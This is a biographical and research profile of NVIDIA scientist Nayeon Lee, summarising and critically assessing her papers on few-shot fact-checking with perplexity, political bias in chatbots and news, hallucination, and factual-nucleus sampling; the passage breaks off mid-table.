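# Nayeon Lee: from doctoral research at HKUST to NVIDIA

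## Who is Nayeon Lee, and how is her career documented?

Nayeon Lee is a research scientist at NVIDIA, the American chipmaker. She works on large language models, which generate text in chatbots, and on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. She earned her doctorate in Electronic and Computer Engineering at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) under Pascale Fung. On her home page, Lee lists the subjects of her doctorate as hallucination (language models making things up), fact-checking (using software to test whether claims are true) and bias mitigation (removing slant from text).

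Little public information exists about Nayeon Lee's career. Her home page is a few lines long, and she last updated it in October 2023. The other sources are a thesis, an entry in a university calendar, a speaker profile and the author lists of about two dozen co-authored papers. Several researchers share her name, so a paper listed under it may be someone else's.

### A dated outline

The exact dates below come from Lee's page. The years come from her thesis and her page (*Nayeon Lee*) in dblp, a large computer science bibliography.

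| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | First paper with Fung's group |
| 2018 | First paper on fact-checking |
| 2020 | First paper with researchers at Facebook AI |
| February 14, 2022 | Starts an internship with NVIDIA's Applied Deep Learning team |
| June 20, 2022 | Starts an internship at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory |
| 2023 | Doctoral thesis |
| August 14, 2023 | Joins NVIDIA as a full-time research scientist |

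*Emojive! Collecting Emotion Data from Speech and Facial Expression Using Mobile Game* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a phone game in which players act out one of six emotions, such as loneliness or anger, and neural networks predict it from voice and face. Each round adds labeled recordings to the group's data. The topic is fairly far from Lee's later subjects. In 2018 she was first author of a fact-checking paper with Chien-Sheng Wu and Fung. First authors in this field have usually done most of the work, so by then she had probably settled on what became the subject of her thesis.

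It is unclear when Lee began her doctorate. She lists no start date or earlier degree on her page, and neither seems to be on the public record. The 2017 paper shows she was working with Fung's group by then, but students often publish with a group before enrolling as doctoral candidates.

Her news list has no end dates for the internships. If she left NVIDIA before she started at Meta, the NVIDIA internship, the first of two in 2022, lasted at most eighteen weeks. The list also omits an earlier internship at Facebook AI, as Meta's AI research arm was then called. The 2020 paper comes from that internship. She joined NVIDIA's permanent staff exactly eighteen months after she first started there as an intern.

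The thesis, *Mitigating Misinformation with Language Models*, is 101 pages long. Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. An HKUST calendar entry, *PHD in Electronic & Comp Engg*, has the same title and lists "LEE, Nayeon" as the candidate. The entry is undated, so it is hard to tell whether the university examined her before or after she started at NVIDIA. Since she joined the company, her name has appeared on its papers about multimodal and reasoning models, which are the only evidence of what she has done there.

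### Pascale Fung and CAiRE

Fung holds a chair in two HKUST departments, Electronic and Computer Engineering and Computer Science and Engineering. From 2018 to 2024 she also directed the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE), where her research group was based. Privacy Conference 2018's speaker biography, *Pascale Fung*, describes CAiRE as an interdisciplinary centre spanning all four of HKUST's schools. Fung's university biography gives its purpose as promoting "human-centric AI". Andrea Madotto, a frequent co-author of Lee's, belonged to CAiRE but, like Lee, took his doctorate in Electronic and Computer Engineering, according to Underline's *Andrea Madotto*.

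Dialogue systems were a large part of the group's work. Madotto studied how to model conversation and control what a system generates. The research themes on Fung's current page include chatbots that hallucinate less and produce less toxic text, misinformation detection, bias mitigation, and resources for Asian and African languages with little digital text. The 2017 emotion game fits another of her themes, machines that recognize human feelings.

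Several of Lee's early papers combine these interests. In 2019 she wrote a paper with Madotto and Fung on social stereotypes in chatbots, and another with Yejin Bang, Jamin Shin and Fung on sexist remarks in television series. In 2021 she was second author on a paper led by Bang about how chatbots handle politically sensitive topics. Bang became Lee's most frequent co-author after Fung.

Fung has since moved much of her work outside the university. She was Senior Director of AI Research at Meta's FAIR and is now co-founder and Chief Research and Innovation Officer of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). The World Economic Forum's 2026 profile, *Pascale Fung*, confirms that post and her HKUST chair. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* also lists Yann LeCun on the founding team. The company develops world models, which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what will happen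 next in a physical setting. Fung advised Meta on responsible AI in 2022, the year Lee interned there, but no record connects the two appointments.

### Other researchers named Nayeon Lee

The ACL Anthology, the main open archive of research on language processing, lists twenty papers on a single author page for Nayeon Lee, but they belong to at least two people with that name. Fung co-authored thirteen of the papers. Alice Oh, a professor at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, co-authored four others.

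The Nayeon Lee who is Oh's colleague studies how well language technology works across different cultures. For CREHate (2024), she and her co-authors had people in five English-speaking countries judge whether posts were hateful, and all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of them. KoBBQ (2024) adapts an American test of social bias to Korean stereotypes. BLEnD (2024) tests language models on everyday life in different cultures, and FINEST (2026) is a scheme for finding faults in answers to sensitive questions. Oh lists BLEnD among her recent publications. Yoo, another co-author, marks this Nayeon Lee as one of KoBBQ's four joint first authors.

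Co-authors are a much better guide than subject matter for telling the two women apart, because both worked on bias in language models. In 2024 the KAIST researcher had a paper on it called KoBBQ, and the HKUST graduate had a study of political bias with Bang, Delong Chen and Fung. Three of the twenty papers have neither Fung nor Oh as a co-author, and two of those are easy to place. One is the 2020 paper with Facebook AI, whose other five authors all appear with Lee and Fung on a misinformation paper the next year. The second comes from NVIDIA in 2022. Nothing ties the third, a 2026 paper called CORAL, to either researcher. Usernames are also a small clue. The code for CREHate is in an account named nlee0212, while the HKUST graduate uses the name nayeon7lee for her home page.

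The problem is worse at dblp, where the editors warn that their page is "not intended to be the bibliography of an actual person". In January 2026 the page had fifty records, many of them preprint and published versions of the same work. Six belong to the KAIST researcher. Four more, on attacks on cryptographic hardware, semiconductor manufacturing and the design of flexible disc parts, share no co-authors with the KAIST researcher's records or the HKUST graduate's. The remaining forty fit the HKUST graduate, though the match is less certain for two of them, the preprint and journal versions of *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a collection of language-model tests with hundreds of authors. Fung and Madotto are also on that author list, which makes the attribution likely, but the list doesn't show what Lee contributed.

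There is good evidence that the Nayeon Lee on NVIDIA's recent papers is the one from Hong Kong. Lee and Fung wrote a 2022 paper on factual accuracy with a team from NVIDIA that included Wei Ping. Ping also worked on NVLM (2024), a family of multimodal models, with Wenliang Dai and Zihan Liu, who had both written papers with Lee and Fung in Hong Kong. The profile *Nayeon LEE* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, links to Lee's home page and lists a single paper, NVLM. Ping and another NVLM author, Boxin Wang, are also her co-authors on two NVIDIA papers from 2025.

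### Talks and public statements

Lee has reviewed papers for the main language-processing conferences and served on their program committees. Her profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference recordings, lists six presentations, each of a research paper. Bang is first author of three of the papers, so Lee may not have given every talk. The outdated profile still describes her as a final-year doctoral student, although one of the six papers dates from 2024.

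General searches for Lee's name turn up no interview, essay or statement on AI safety, risk or governance. Fung, by contrast, has served on World Economic Forum councils, represented HKUST at the Partnership on AI, and joined a group drafting a standard for how organizations should govern AI. Lee's views have to be inferred from her papers, which is uncertain because each has several authors. The closest thing to a policy position is in the 2024 study of political bias, where Lee, the third author, and her three co-authors argue for "fine-grained and explainable measures of political biases" so that users know about those biases.

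### Concepts needed to follow the papers

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. (Most models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "located" 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.07 over thousands of other words. To write, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model can also score a text that somebody else wrote. To do this, we read off the probability it gave to each word that actually came next.

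Perplexity condenses those probabilities into a single number. For a text of N words it is

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to that word in light of the words before it. Suppose a three-word text receives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means that the text was closer to what the model expected.

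Perplexity could help check facts. A model trained on a lot of mostly accurate text should assign lower perplexity to "Paris is the capital of France" than to "Paris is the capital of Peru", and Lee and her co-authors built a method on such differences. The worry is that perplexity measures familiarity, so a false claim that thousands of websites repeat may well score lower than an obscure true one.

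Fact-checking usually takes two steps. To check the claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", a system first searches a trusted source such as Wikipedia and retrieves a sentence with the opening date, 1889. It then compares the two and concludes that the sentence refutes the claim. The search may miss the right sentence, or the comparison may go wrong even when the search finds it. There may be no evidence to retrieve for a rumor about something that happened an hour ago.

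Researchers adapt a general model to a job like this one by fine-tuning it. They take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on a smaller set made for the purpose, such as several thousand claims that people have labeled true or false. The training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the correct label becomes the more probable output. Labeling takes the most work because somebody has to research each claim.

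Hallucination is generated text that the model's source material or established facts do not support. If a news article reports that a company cut 200 jobs and a model's summary adds that the chief executive resigned, the addition is a hallucination with respect to the article, even if the chief executive did resign. When there is no source text, as when someone asks a chatbot where a chemist was born and it names the wrong city, the answer has to be checked against outside knowledge. Both errors can occur because a model writes by producing a probable continuation, which may be false.

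## What did she study during her doctorate at HKUST?

Lee's thesis on misinformation is about three limits of ordinary fact-checking. Training a fact-checking model takes a lot of expensive labeled data. Fast-moving political and economic stories often have no reliable evidence yet. And some news misleads without making a false statement, through slanted wording or selection of facts, which researchers call framing bias.

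To reduce the data needed, Lee used the probabilities from an existing language model as a sign of whether a claim is true. For stories without evidence, she trained a model to recognize the style of misinformation, drawing on UnifiedM2, a system she built with researchers at Facebook AI. For framing bias, she had a model write a neutral summary of slanted articles. She was first author on the papers behind all three methods, sharing that position with Yejin Bang on one paper. Her thesis abstract leaves out her work on chatbots and hallucination, much of which Bang or Ziwei Ji led.

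### Fact-checking with few labeled examples

The 2018 paper by Lee, Chien-Sheng Wu and Fung deals with the search for evidence. A common method, TF-IDF, ranks sentences by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Lee and her co-authors instead used a small neural network that compares the words of the claim with those of each candidate sentence. Their ranker raised the F1 score for retrieved evidence by 38.80% and ran 65 times faster than TF-IDF. (F1 combines the share of the right evidence that a system finds with the share of its results that are right.) The network still had to learn from a large set of labeled claims, a requirement that Lee later tried to avoid.

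Her main attempt at few-shot fact-checking used perplexity. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021) begins with a few sentences scored by GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 96.74, which rose to 201.10 when "helps" replaced "prevents". A claim that 5G networks can spread diseases scored 826.70. One of the five authors, Madian Khabsa, worked at Facebook AI, but the HKUST authors ran the experiments and compiled the two new datasets.

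To check a claim, the system puts a piece of evidence in front of it and has the model read both. It then computes perplexity over the claim alone:

PPL(claim | evidence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_C)^(−1/C)

C is the number of tokens in the claim, and each p is the probability of a claim token given the evidence and the claim tokens before it. The evidence's own tokens don't count toward the score.

The labeled examples serve only to set a threshold. Suppose there are two, a true claim with a perplexity of 40 and a false one with a perplexity of 200. A threshold of 120 separates them, so a new claim that scores 90 counts as supported and one that scores 150 counts as unsupported. The program tries thresholds from 0 to 1,000 and keeps the best. Two examples can be enough because the program never retrains the model. "Unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence refutes and claims it doesn't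 settle.

The team tested this on three sets of claims. The first contains scientific statements and myths about Covid-19, the second contains Covid claims that PolitiFact journalists had rated, and the third comes from FEVER, a standard test set of altered Wikipedia sentences. The table gives accuracy first and macro-F1 second. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two labels, so a system can't do well by ignoring the rarer one.

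| Claims | Always choosing the commoner label | Perplexity, 2 examples | Perplexity, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid science (172) | 58.72% / 37.00% | 66.75% / 64.39% | 74.73% / 73.83% |
| Covid, PolitiFact (340) | 77.35% / 43.62% | 62.61% / 53.61% | 73.63% / 59.91% |
| FEVER (6,666) | 50.00% / 33.33% | 61.92% / 57.50% | 67.48% / 64.70% |

With two labelled examples, GPT-2 perplexity beat all four fine-tuned models on every dataset. That is an advantage when labels are scarce, but the fine-tuned models were easy to beat because they had learned almost nothing from two claims. On the PolitiFact claims, calling every claim unsupported would have been more accurate than the perplexity method, even when the method had 50 examples. The evidence for those claims was also PolitiFact's own written justification, so a journalist had already done the difficult work of checking them.

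Lee and colleagues don't directly answer the objection that perplexity measures familiarity rather than truth, and none of their experiments separates familiar falsehoods from obscure truths. They do acknowledge that the relevant facts may be missing from a model's training data or poorly retained by the model, which is why they add the evidence.

The evidence clearly improves accuracy. When they tested the largest GPT-2 model without it, accuracy on FEVER with 50 examples fell from 73.67% to 56.69%, not far above chance. On Covid science it fell only from 78.23% to 73.35%. GPT-2 is older than the pandemic, so it can't have learned these facts in training. Its accuracy without evidence may come from general medical knowledge, or just from the odd wording of many myths. The Covid myths are also a weak test of the objection, because the model had not seen them before, even though they were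 common among people.

Even with good evidence, perplexity may not expose a false claim, because it averages over the whole claim. If a ten-token claim has one wrong date, and the evidence makes that date 500 times less probable than the right one, the perplexity rises by a factor of 500^(1/10), or about 1.9. Among the true sentences in the paper's opening examples, the highest perplexity is more than four times the lowest. A single threshold can therefore miss a small but decisive error in a sentence that is otherwise easy to predict.

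The negation test supports the same conclusion. The team added a negated copy of every Covid science claim, for example by changing "is" to "is not", and flipped its label. With two examples, accuracy dropped from 66.75% to 52.98%. This is barely better than random guessing, because the enlarged set has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A fine-tuned model did worse, at 46.75%.

More modestly, Lee and colleagues also suggest ranking claims by perplexity so that human fact-checkers see the most doubtful ones first. On both Covid sets, over 80% of the top-ranked claims were unsupported at every cutoff the team used. This is a small gain for the PolitiFact claims, since 77% of the whole set was unsupported. Ranking still seems the better use of the method, because a person makes the final decision. In her thesis, Lee treats perplexity as a reliable stand-in for factual accuracy,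 which is too strong for these results.

### Political slant in chatbots and news

Lee's work on bias began with chatbots. In *Exploring Social Bias in Chatbots using Stereotype Knowledge*, a four-page workshop paper, Lee, Madotto and Fung (2019) measured how often a chatbot agreed or disagreed with stereotypes about races and genders. The approach also let them compare chatbots with people.

Two years later, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to politics in *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots*. They defined political prudence as the ability to give safe and neutral replies in a political context. Safe replies contain no offensive, hostile or toxic language, and neutral replies take no side. Chatbots at the time usually changed the subject when politics came up, which the team considered safe but evasive.

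They filled templates with the names of American politicians, contested topics and political beliefs to make 458 neutral messages and 545 slanted ones. They then used three models to score the replies of six chatbots. One detected offensive language and another detected the style of highly partisan news. For the slanted messages, the third checked whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with the user, since either would mean taking a side. Lee was second author, but two of the three measures came from papers she had led in 2019, the stereotype study and an entry in a competition to detect partisan news.

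The chatbot PersonaChat gave offensive replies to only 5.42% of the neutral messages, yet the classifier marked 73.58% of its replies as highly partisan. The best scores came from a version of Facebook's Blenderbot that the team had modified to answer political messages with text from Wikipedia. On the same messages, 1.09% of its replies were offensive and 15.07% were highly partisan.

The partisanship scores are of doubtful value because the classifier was trained on news articles, so it may score casual chat as partisan and encyclopedia prose as neutral. When told that Alaskans would vote for Trump, the modified Blenderbot replied with the date of the 2016 election, which is neutral but barely engages with the remark. Human judges still preferred it to plain Blenderbot for a long conversation in 61.7% of comparisons, though they found it less human. There were only 60 dialogues per pair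 of chatbots, each with a single judge. All six systems are now only of historical interest.

Lee's largest project on framing bias was *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to turn left-wing, centrist and right-wing news reports of one event into a single neutral summary. The team collected 3,564 sets of three articles from AllSides, an American site that publishes such reports side by side with a neutral summary by an expert. Fact-checking doesn't work well against framing bias, because two reports can differ sharply without either being false. After a killing in Portland, for example, one outlet wrote of a "suspect" and a "protester" and another of a "gunman" and a "victim".

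The team noticed that headlines usually carry the same slant as their articles, and designed the model around this. The model, a fine-tuned version of Facebook's BART, takes the three headlines and articles in random order. It writes a neutral headline first, and this guides the summary it writes next.

To measure bias, Lee and her colleagues used a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness and emotional intensity. The metric ignores every word that also appears in the expert's summary, so a summary about a riot isn't penalized for the word "riot" if the expert used it too. It then adds up the intensity of the remaining words that are clearly pleasant or unpleasant. A lower total means less bias. Human judges, all from outside the United States, compared 50 pairs of summaries and agreed with the metric 80% of the time.

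The source articles averaged 10.40 on this scale. An ordinary BART summarizer reduced the score to 3.32, a version trained on the AllSides data to 2.85, and the headline-first model to 2.53. Most of the reduction therefore came from summarizing, and writing the headline first added little. Because the metric is a sum, longer texts tend to score higher, which may explain part of the drop. The metric also can't detect a slanted choice of facts presented in calm language. Lee and colleagues warn that automatic tools may replace a known bias with a new one, and recommend showing readers the original articles next to the summary.

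Bang, Lee and Fung returned to framing bias in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss* (2023). They trained a model to reduce the difference in emotional tone between opposing articles, and found that this worked best on bias that came from selective reporting of facts.

The collaboration produced another paper after Lee left HKUST. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied eleven publicly downloadable models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. The paper gives Lee's affiliation as HKUST although she had joined NVIDIA seven months earlier, so she probably did her part before leaving. The team asked each model for headlines on a topic, citing the finding in NeuS that headlines reveal slant. They then asked the same model for headlines in favor and against, and measured which group the first set resembled more.

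Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic came out neutral. The models leaned liberal overall, but some were conservative on particular topics, such as immigration. Larger models weren't reliably more neutral. One weakness of the method is that a headline may report an opinion without endorsing it. For example, Bang and colleagues link a model's opposition to the death penalty to headlines about Pope Francis calling for its abolition, though a neutral newspaper could print the same words.

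Later studies of other models also found a lean to the left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) had models answer a German voting-advice quiz and found the strongest lean in the larger ones. Junho Yoo and Youhyun Shin's *Fair or Framed?* (2025) found that seven models rarely wrote neutral news articles, even when given balanced opinions. But in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers 300 variations of a political questionnaire, the results depended heavily on the language, instructions and answer format. The 2024 study used one basic wording for its headline requests, so its exact scores are less trustworthy than the broad pattern.

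### Hallucination

While working on neutral summaries, Lee unexpectedly found that models could introduce political bias by hallucinating. Two models designed to summarize several documents at once scored 7.51 and 8.61 for bias, far worse than those designed for single articles. When Lee and her colleagues read the output, they found political material that was in none of the sources. One article said President Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story. The summary added invented tweets in which Trump accused the "fake news media" of trying to make the story look true. The team suspected the models were repeating text from their training data. They believed nobody had previously described hallucination as a source of political bias.

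The headline-first model had trouble with accuracy too. It scored 45.95% on FeQA, which tests whether questions get the same answers from a summary and its source, against 58.50% for the version without headlines. In one summary that the paper presents as a success, the House Intelligence Committee requests documents about Trump. According to the left-leaning source article, the Judiciary Committee requested them.

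The summary contradicts its source, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Ji and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness, or agreement with the source, from factuality, or agreement with the world. An extrinsic hallucination can be factual and even useful, though most researchers treat it with caution. The survey covers summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation and the description of data and images. Much hallucination comes from training data in which the reference answer contains facts missing from the source, because a model trained on such pairs learns to add things. Lee was second of eleven authors, but the survey doesn't specify who wrote which part, so her share is hard to judge.

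She was third author, after Ji and Zihan Liu, on *RHO (ρ)* (2022), which describes a system meant to reduce both kinds of error in conversation. The system uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked triples such as "X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer". When someone mentions *X-Men 2*, the system adds the graph's numerical representation of the film to the model's own representation of those words. It then adds information from all the related triples, weighting the relevant ones more heavily. The model writes several replies, and a second network picks the one from which it can best retrace the path through the graph, so a reply that names the wrong director should be rejected.

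Human judges rated 81.67% of RHO's replies faithful, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier system. Part of that lead came from the underlying model, since RHO used BART and the earlier system used GPT-2. When the team added the earlier method to BART, it reached 75.00%. Choosing among several replies contributed one percentage point. The judges still found unverifiable material in about a tenth of the replies.

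The training conversations were part of the problem. In one, the speaker says that the actress Judy Davis was in *My Brilliant Career*. This is true but isn't in the facts supplied, so the human reply is an extrinsic hallucination by the survey's definition. Ji and colleagues also report that RHO sometimes gave stiff or irrelevant replies because it followed the graph so closely.

By 2023 the group was studying ChatGPT and similar models. Lee was third of thirteen authors on Bang's *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT* (2023), and fourth of six on Ji's *Towards Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Self Reflection* (2023). In Ji's method, a model generates background knowledge for a medical question, then an answer, and revises both through repeated feedback.

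## What did she do as an intern at Facebook AI, NVIDIA and Meta?

Lee interned at three company laboratories as a doctoral student, and at least two of the internships led to papers. At Facebook AI she tested whether a language model could check facts from memory. At NVIDIA she measured how often models make factual errors when they write freely, and found ways to reduce those errors. Her internship at Meta's FAIR began in June 2022, but it is unclear what she worked on there because she names no project or supervisor on her home page.

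### Facebook AI: checking facts from memory

Footnotes on two papers give a rough date for the Facebook AI internship. According to the first paper's footnote, she did the work while at the company. VentureBeat covered that paper in *Facebook researchers propose using language models for fact checking* on June 9, 2020, so she had probably been there in the first half of that year or shortly before. The second paper is from April 2021, and according to its footnote, she did part of the work as an intern. Madian Khabsa, who also worked on the perplexity paper, co-authored both.

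In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to check claims without searching for evidence. They used BERT, a Google model that learns by guessing hidden words. To check the claim "Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia after retiring", the system hides "Virginia" and has BERT fill the gap. If BERT fills in "Virginia", the claim looks true.

The team first tried this by hand. Two people chose which word to hide in each of 50 claims and accepted a claim only if BERT's guess matched the hidden word. They were right 55% of the time on average. The automatic version hides the last named entity, such as a person or place, because hiding a word like "the" would test only grammar. A second model, built to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the claim with BERT's completed sentence, which is treated as evidence. A small classifier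 then chooses the label.

The claims came from FEVER, the test set that Lee later used for the perplexity method. FEVER draws on about 5.4 million Wikipedia documents, and people labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The official FEVER score counts an answer only if the system also finds the right evidence. Lee and her co-authors had no retrieved evidence to score, so they reported plain accuracy.

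| System | Searches Wikipedia? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 33% |
| Classifier on top of an unchanged BERT | No | 38% |
| FEVER organizers' baseline | Yes | 48.8% |
| BERT filling in the hidden word | No | 49% |
| BERT fine-tuned on the claims | No | 57% |
| Best system in the 2018 FEVER competition | Yes | 68.21% |
| DREAM, the best system in 2020 | Yes | 77% |

Matching the organizers' baseline without a search was a respectable result for a first attempt. But ordinary fine-tuning did better, also without a search, so the hidden-word step was not the best way to use BERT. The method's precision and recall also imply that it labeled about three quarters of all claims as supported, when only a third were. It recognized just 15% of the claims that lacked enough information.

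Some of BERT's mistakes came from how the claims were phrased. It filled the gap after "Tim Roth was born in" with "London", where the claim had the year 1961. Wikipedia usually puts birth years in brackets after a name and uses "was born in" for places, and BERT made the same mistake on every test claim of this form. Lee and colleagues concluded that the way a model is trained largely determines how to query it. The perplexity method of the following year avoids this problem because it scores the words already in the claim.

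### One model for several kinds of misinformation

Lee, Li and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in the second Facebook paper, *On Unifying Misinformation Detection*. They built UnifiedM2, which classifies a text only by how it is written, without consulting evidence. Earlier systems usually specialized in one kind of misinformation, but the team trained UnifiedM2 on four: 7,984 news sentences labeled for political bias, 1,627 real and fake news articles, 1,705 tweets containing rumors, and 19,538 headlines labeled for clickbait.

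All four tasks share RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT with 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but each has its own small classifier on top. Training on any task changes the shared part, so what the model learns from clickbait can help it with rumors. The team repeated examples from the smaller datasets so that the clickbait headlines wouldn't dominate.

Training one model on all four tasks, rather than a separate RoBERTa for each, raised accuracy from 72.8% to 81.0% on news bias and from 87.6% to 92.9% on rumors. Accuracy on clickbait and fake news rose by less than two points, and the F1 score for fake news fell slightly. The F1 score for rumors reached 92.5% with all four datasets, but adding only the fake news articles to the rumor data cut it from 86.9% to 78.7%, perhaps because long articles are so unlike tweets.

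The team was mainly interested in new kinds of misinformation, for which labels are scarce. They gave the model 50 labeled examples for each of five unfamiliar tasks, including propaganda and false claims about Covid-19. UnifiedM2 had an average macro-F1 of 70.27%, against 65.19% for models trained on one of the original tasks and 41.80% for plain RoBERTa. With only ten examples, its lead over the single-task models shrank to less than two points.

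The results on unseen events are mixed. The rumor tweets cover nine news events, and the team tested on each in turn after training on the other eight. They also retrained the shared part of the model without any rumor data, to keep the test event out of its training. UnifiedM2's accuracy was 64.74%, far above the 48.30% and 39.60% of two earlier systems. But its macro-F1 was 44.74%, lower than the 46.60% of the better earlier system. Lee and colleagues discuss only the accuracy figures. The model may have done well on the more common label and poorly on the other, which would be a serious weakness in a rumor detector.

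Lee and her co-authors justify combining the tasks by saying that all four kinds of text aim to deceive readers. That is doubtful for news bias, since a reporter can slant a sentence without meaning to. Style is also weak evidence about truth, so a model that relies on it may miss a calmly written falsehood or flag an excited report of a real disaster.

### NVIDIA: how often do models get facts wrong?

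Lee's work with NVIDIA's Applied Deep Learning team in 2022 led to her most substantial internship paper, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022). She is the first author and, with Wei Ping, a contact author, and the code is in her GitHub account. The other NVIDIA authors include Mohammad Shoeybi and Bryan Catanzaro, whom she later worked with as an NVIDIA employee.

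Most research on hallucination, including much of what Lee had surveyed with Ziwei Ji, concerned models with a source text to follow. The NVIDIA team studied models that continue a piece of writing without one. They built a test called FactualityPrompts from 8,000 true and 8,000 false FEVER claims. A model reads one claim, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath", and continues the text. The test skips sentences that contain a question mark, a first-person pronoun or no named entity, since these are often opinion or small talk. It checks the rest against Wikipedia with two metrics.

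The first metric is named-entity error:

NE error = named entities missing from the Wikipedia article / all named entities in the output

If a model writes five names, dates or places and two of them aren't in the relevant article, the error is 40%. The second metric, the entailment ratio, is the share of outputs that another language model classifies as following from a matching Wikipedia sentence. It is stricter because an output that Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts counts as a failure.

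Named-entity error can miss mistakes about how named people and characters are related. One of the paper's sample outputs says that Eric Stonestreet played Phil Dunphy in the sitcom *Modern Family* and Ty Burrell played Mitchell. Both actors were in the show, but Burrell played Phil and Stonestreet played Cameron. Searching for the actors' names would not reveal these mistakes. The metric can also penalize a true statement if its names are missing from the article used to check it.

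To test the metrics, one of the paper's authors fact-checked 200 outputs, and two paid workers labeled the same ones. The author's labels had a correlation of 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with named-entity error, where perfect correlations would be 1 and −1. For the majority vote of all three people, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46. Squaring the correlations shows that the entailment ratio accounts for about 66% of the variation in the author's labels, but 22% of the variation in the majority vote.

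The author was one of the three voters, so both workers must often have disagreed with the author. The workers may have been careless, since checking facts is slow. In *REAL Sampling*, a later study by Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), pairs of paid workers also agreed poorly about factuality (a correlation of 0.37). Still, an author who knows how the metrics work isn't an independent judge. Chang and colleagues cite only the higher correlations when they describe the test. The metrics are probably good enough to compare versions of a model, but an error of 33% doesn't mean that a third of the model's statements are false.

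### Larger models made fewer errors

The team tested five models trained on the same text, and the table gives the named-entity error for each. The first two columns of results are for nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely words, and the last is for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word.

| Parameters | True prompts | False prompts | True prompts, greedy |
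|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.69% | 67.71% | 48.55% |
| 357 million | 56.70% | 60.80% | 43.04% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.42% | 56.82% | 39.87% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.59% | 47.49% | 28.06% |
| 530 billion | 33.30% | 40.49% | 20.85% |

Larger models did better in every column. This seems to conflict with results on TruthfulQA, a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, on which larger models were generally less truthful. Lee and colleagues say that TruthfulQA tests "conceptual knowledge", including common misconceptions, while theirs tests "factual knowledge" about particular things.

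The reply is reasonable, but the two kinds of knowledge are not clearly separate. A simpler explanation, under which both findings can be right, is that larger models reproduce their training text more closely. This makes them more accurate when the text is mostly right, as it usually is about an actor's films, and less accurate when many people repeat the same myth. The NVIDIA results offer some support for this. False prompts raised the error by about four points in the smallest model and seven in the largest, and Lee and her co-authors suggest that larger models may be better at imitating a false prompt.

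### Reducing the errors

Nucleus sampling can turn a model's uncertainty into a factual error. Suppose a model is about to write Barack Obama's birth year and assigns probabilities of 0.50 to 1961, 0.20 to 1962, 0.15 to 1960 and 0.10 to 1963. With a threshold of p = 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Here it keeps all four years, so the model would write a wrong one nearly half the time. A threshold of 0.3 would leave only 1961, the correct year.

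Greedy decoding avoids this risk but produces dull, repetitive text. Given a sentence about Michael Jordan, the largest model wrote that the NBA was the world's most popular basketball league, then repeated the sentence until it reached the length limit.

Lee and her co-authors looked for a compromise. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, when many continuations could still be true. By the time a model has written "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the threshold as the sentence goes on:

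p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting threshold, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is its minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first three thresholds are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The eleventh is about 0.314. The twelfth would be 0.282, which is below the minimum, so the threshold stays at 0.3 until a full stop, then returns to 0.9.

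The team also changed the training. Simply training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on more Wikipedia text didn't help. One likely reason is that training splits articles into chunks, so a sentence such as "He was the first African-American president" may lose its link to Obama. TopicPrefix puts the article's title in front of every sentence to restore the link.

The other change, the sentence completion loss, makes the model learn only from the later part of each sentence, where the important fact is more likely to be. In the simplest version, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its prediction errors in the first half. This loss had almost no effect alone and helped only in combination with TopicPrefix.

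The results below are for true prompts. Diversity measures how much the wording varies across ten continuations of the same prompt, and repetition measures how often the text gets stuck in a loop.

| Model and training | Sampling | NE error | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, original | Nucleus | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion, original | Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
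| 1.3 billion, original | Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion, more Wikipedia | Nucleus | 52.5% | 0.85 | 0.2% |
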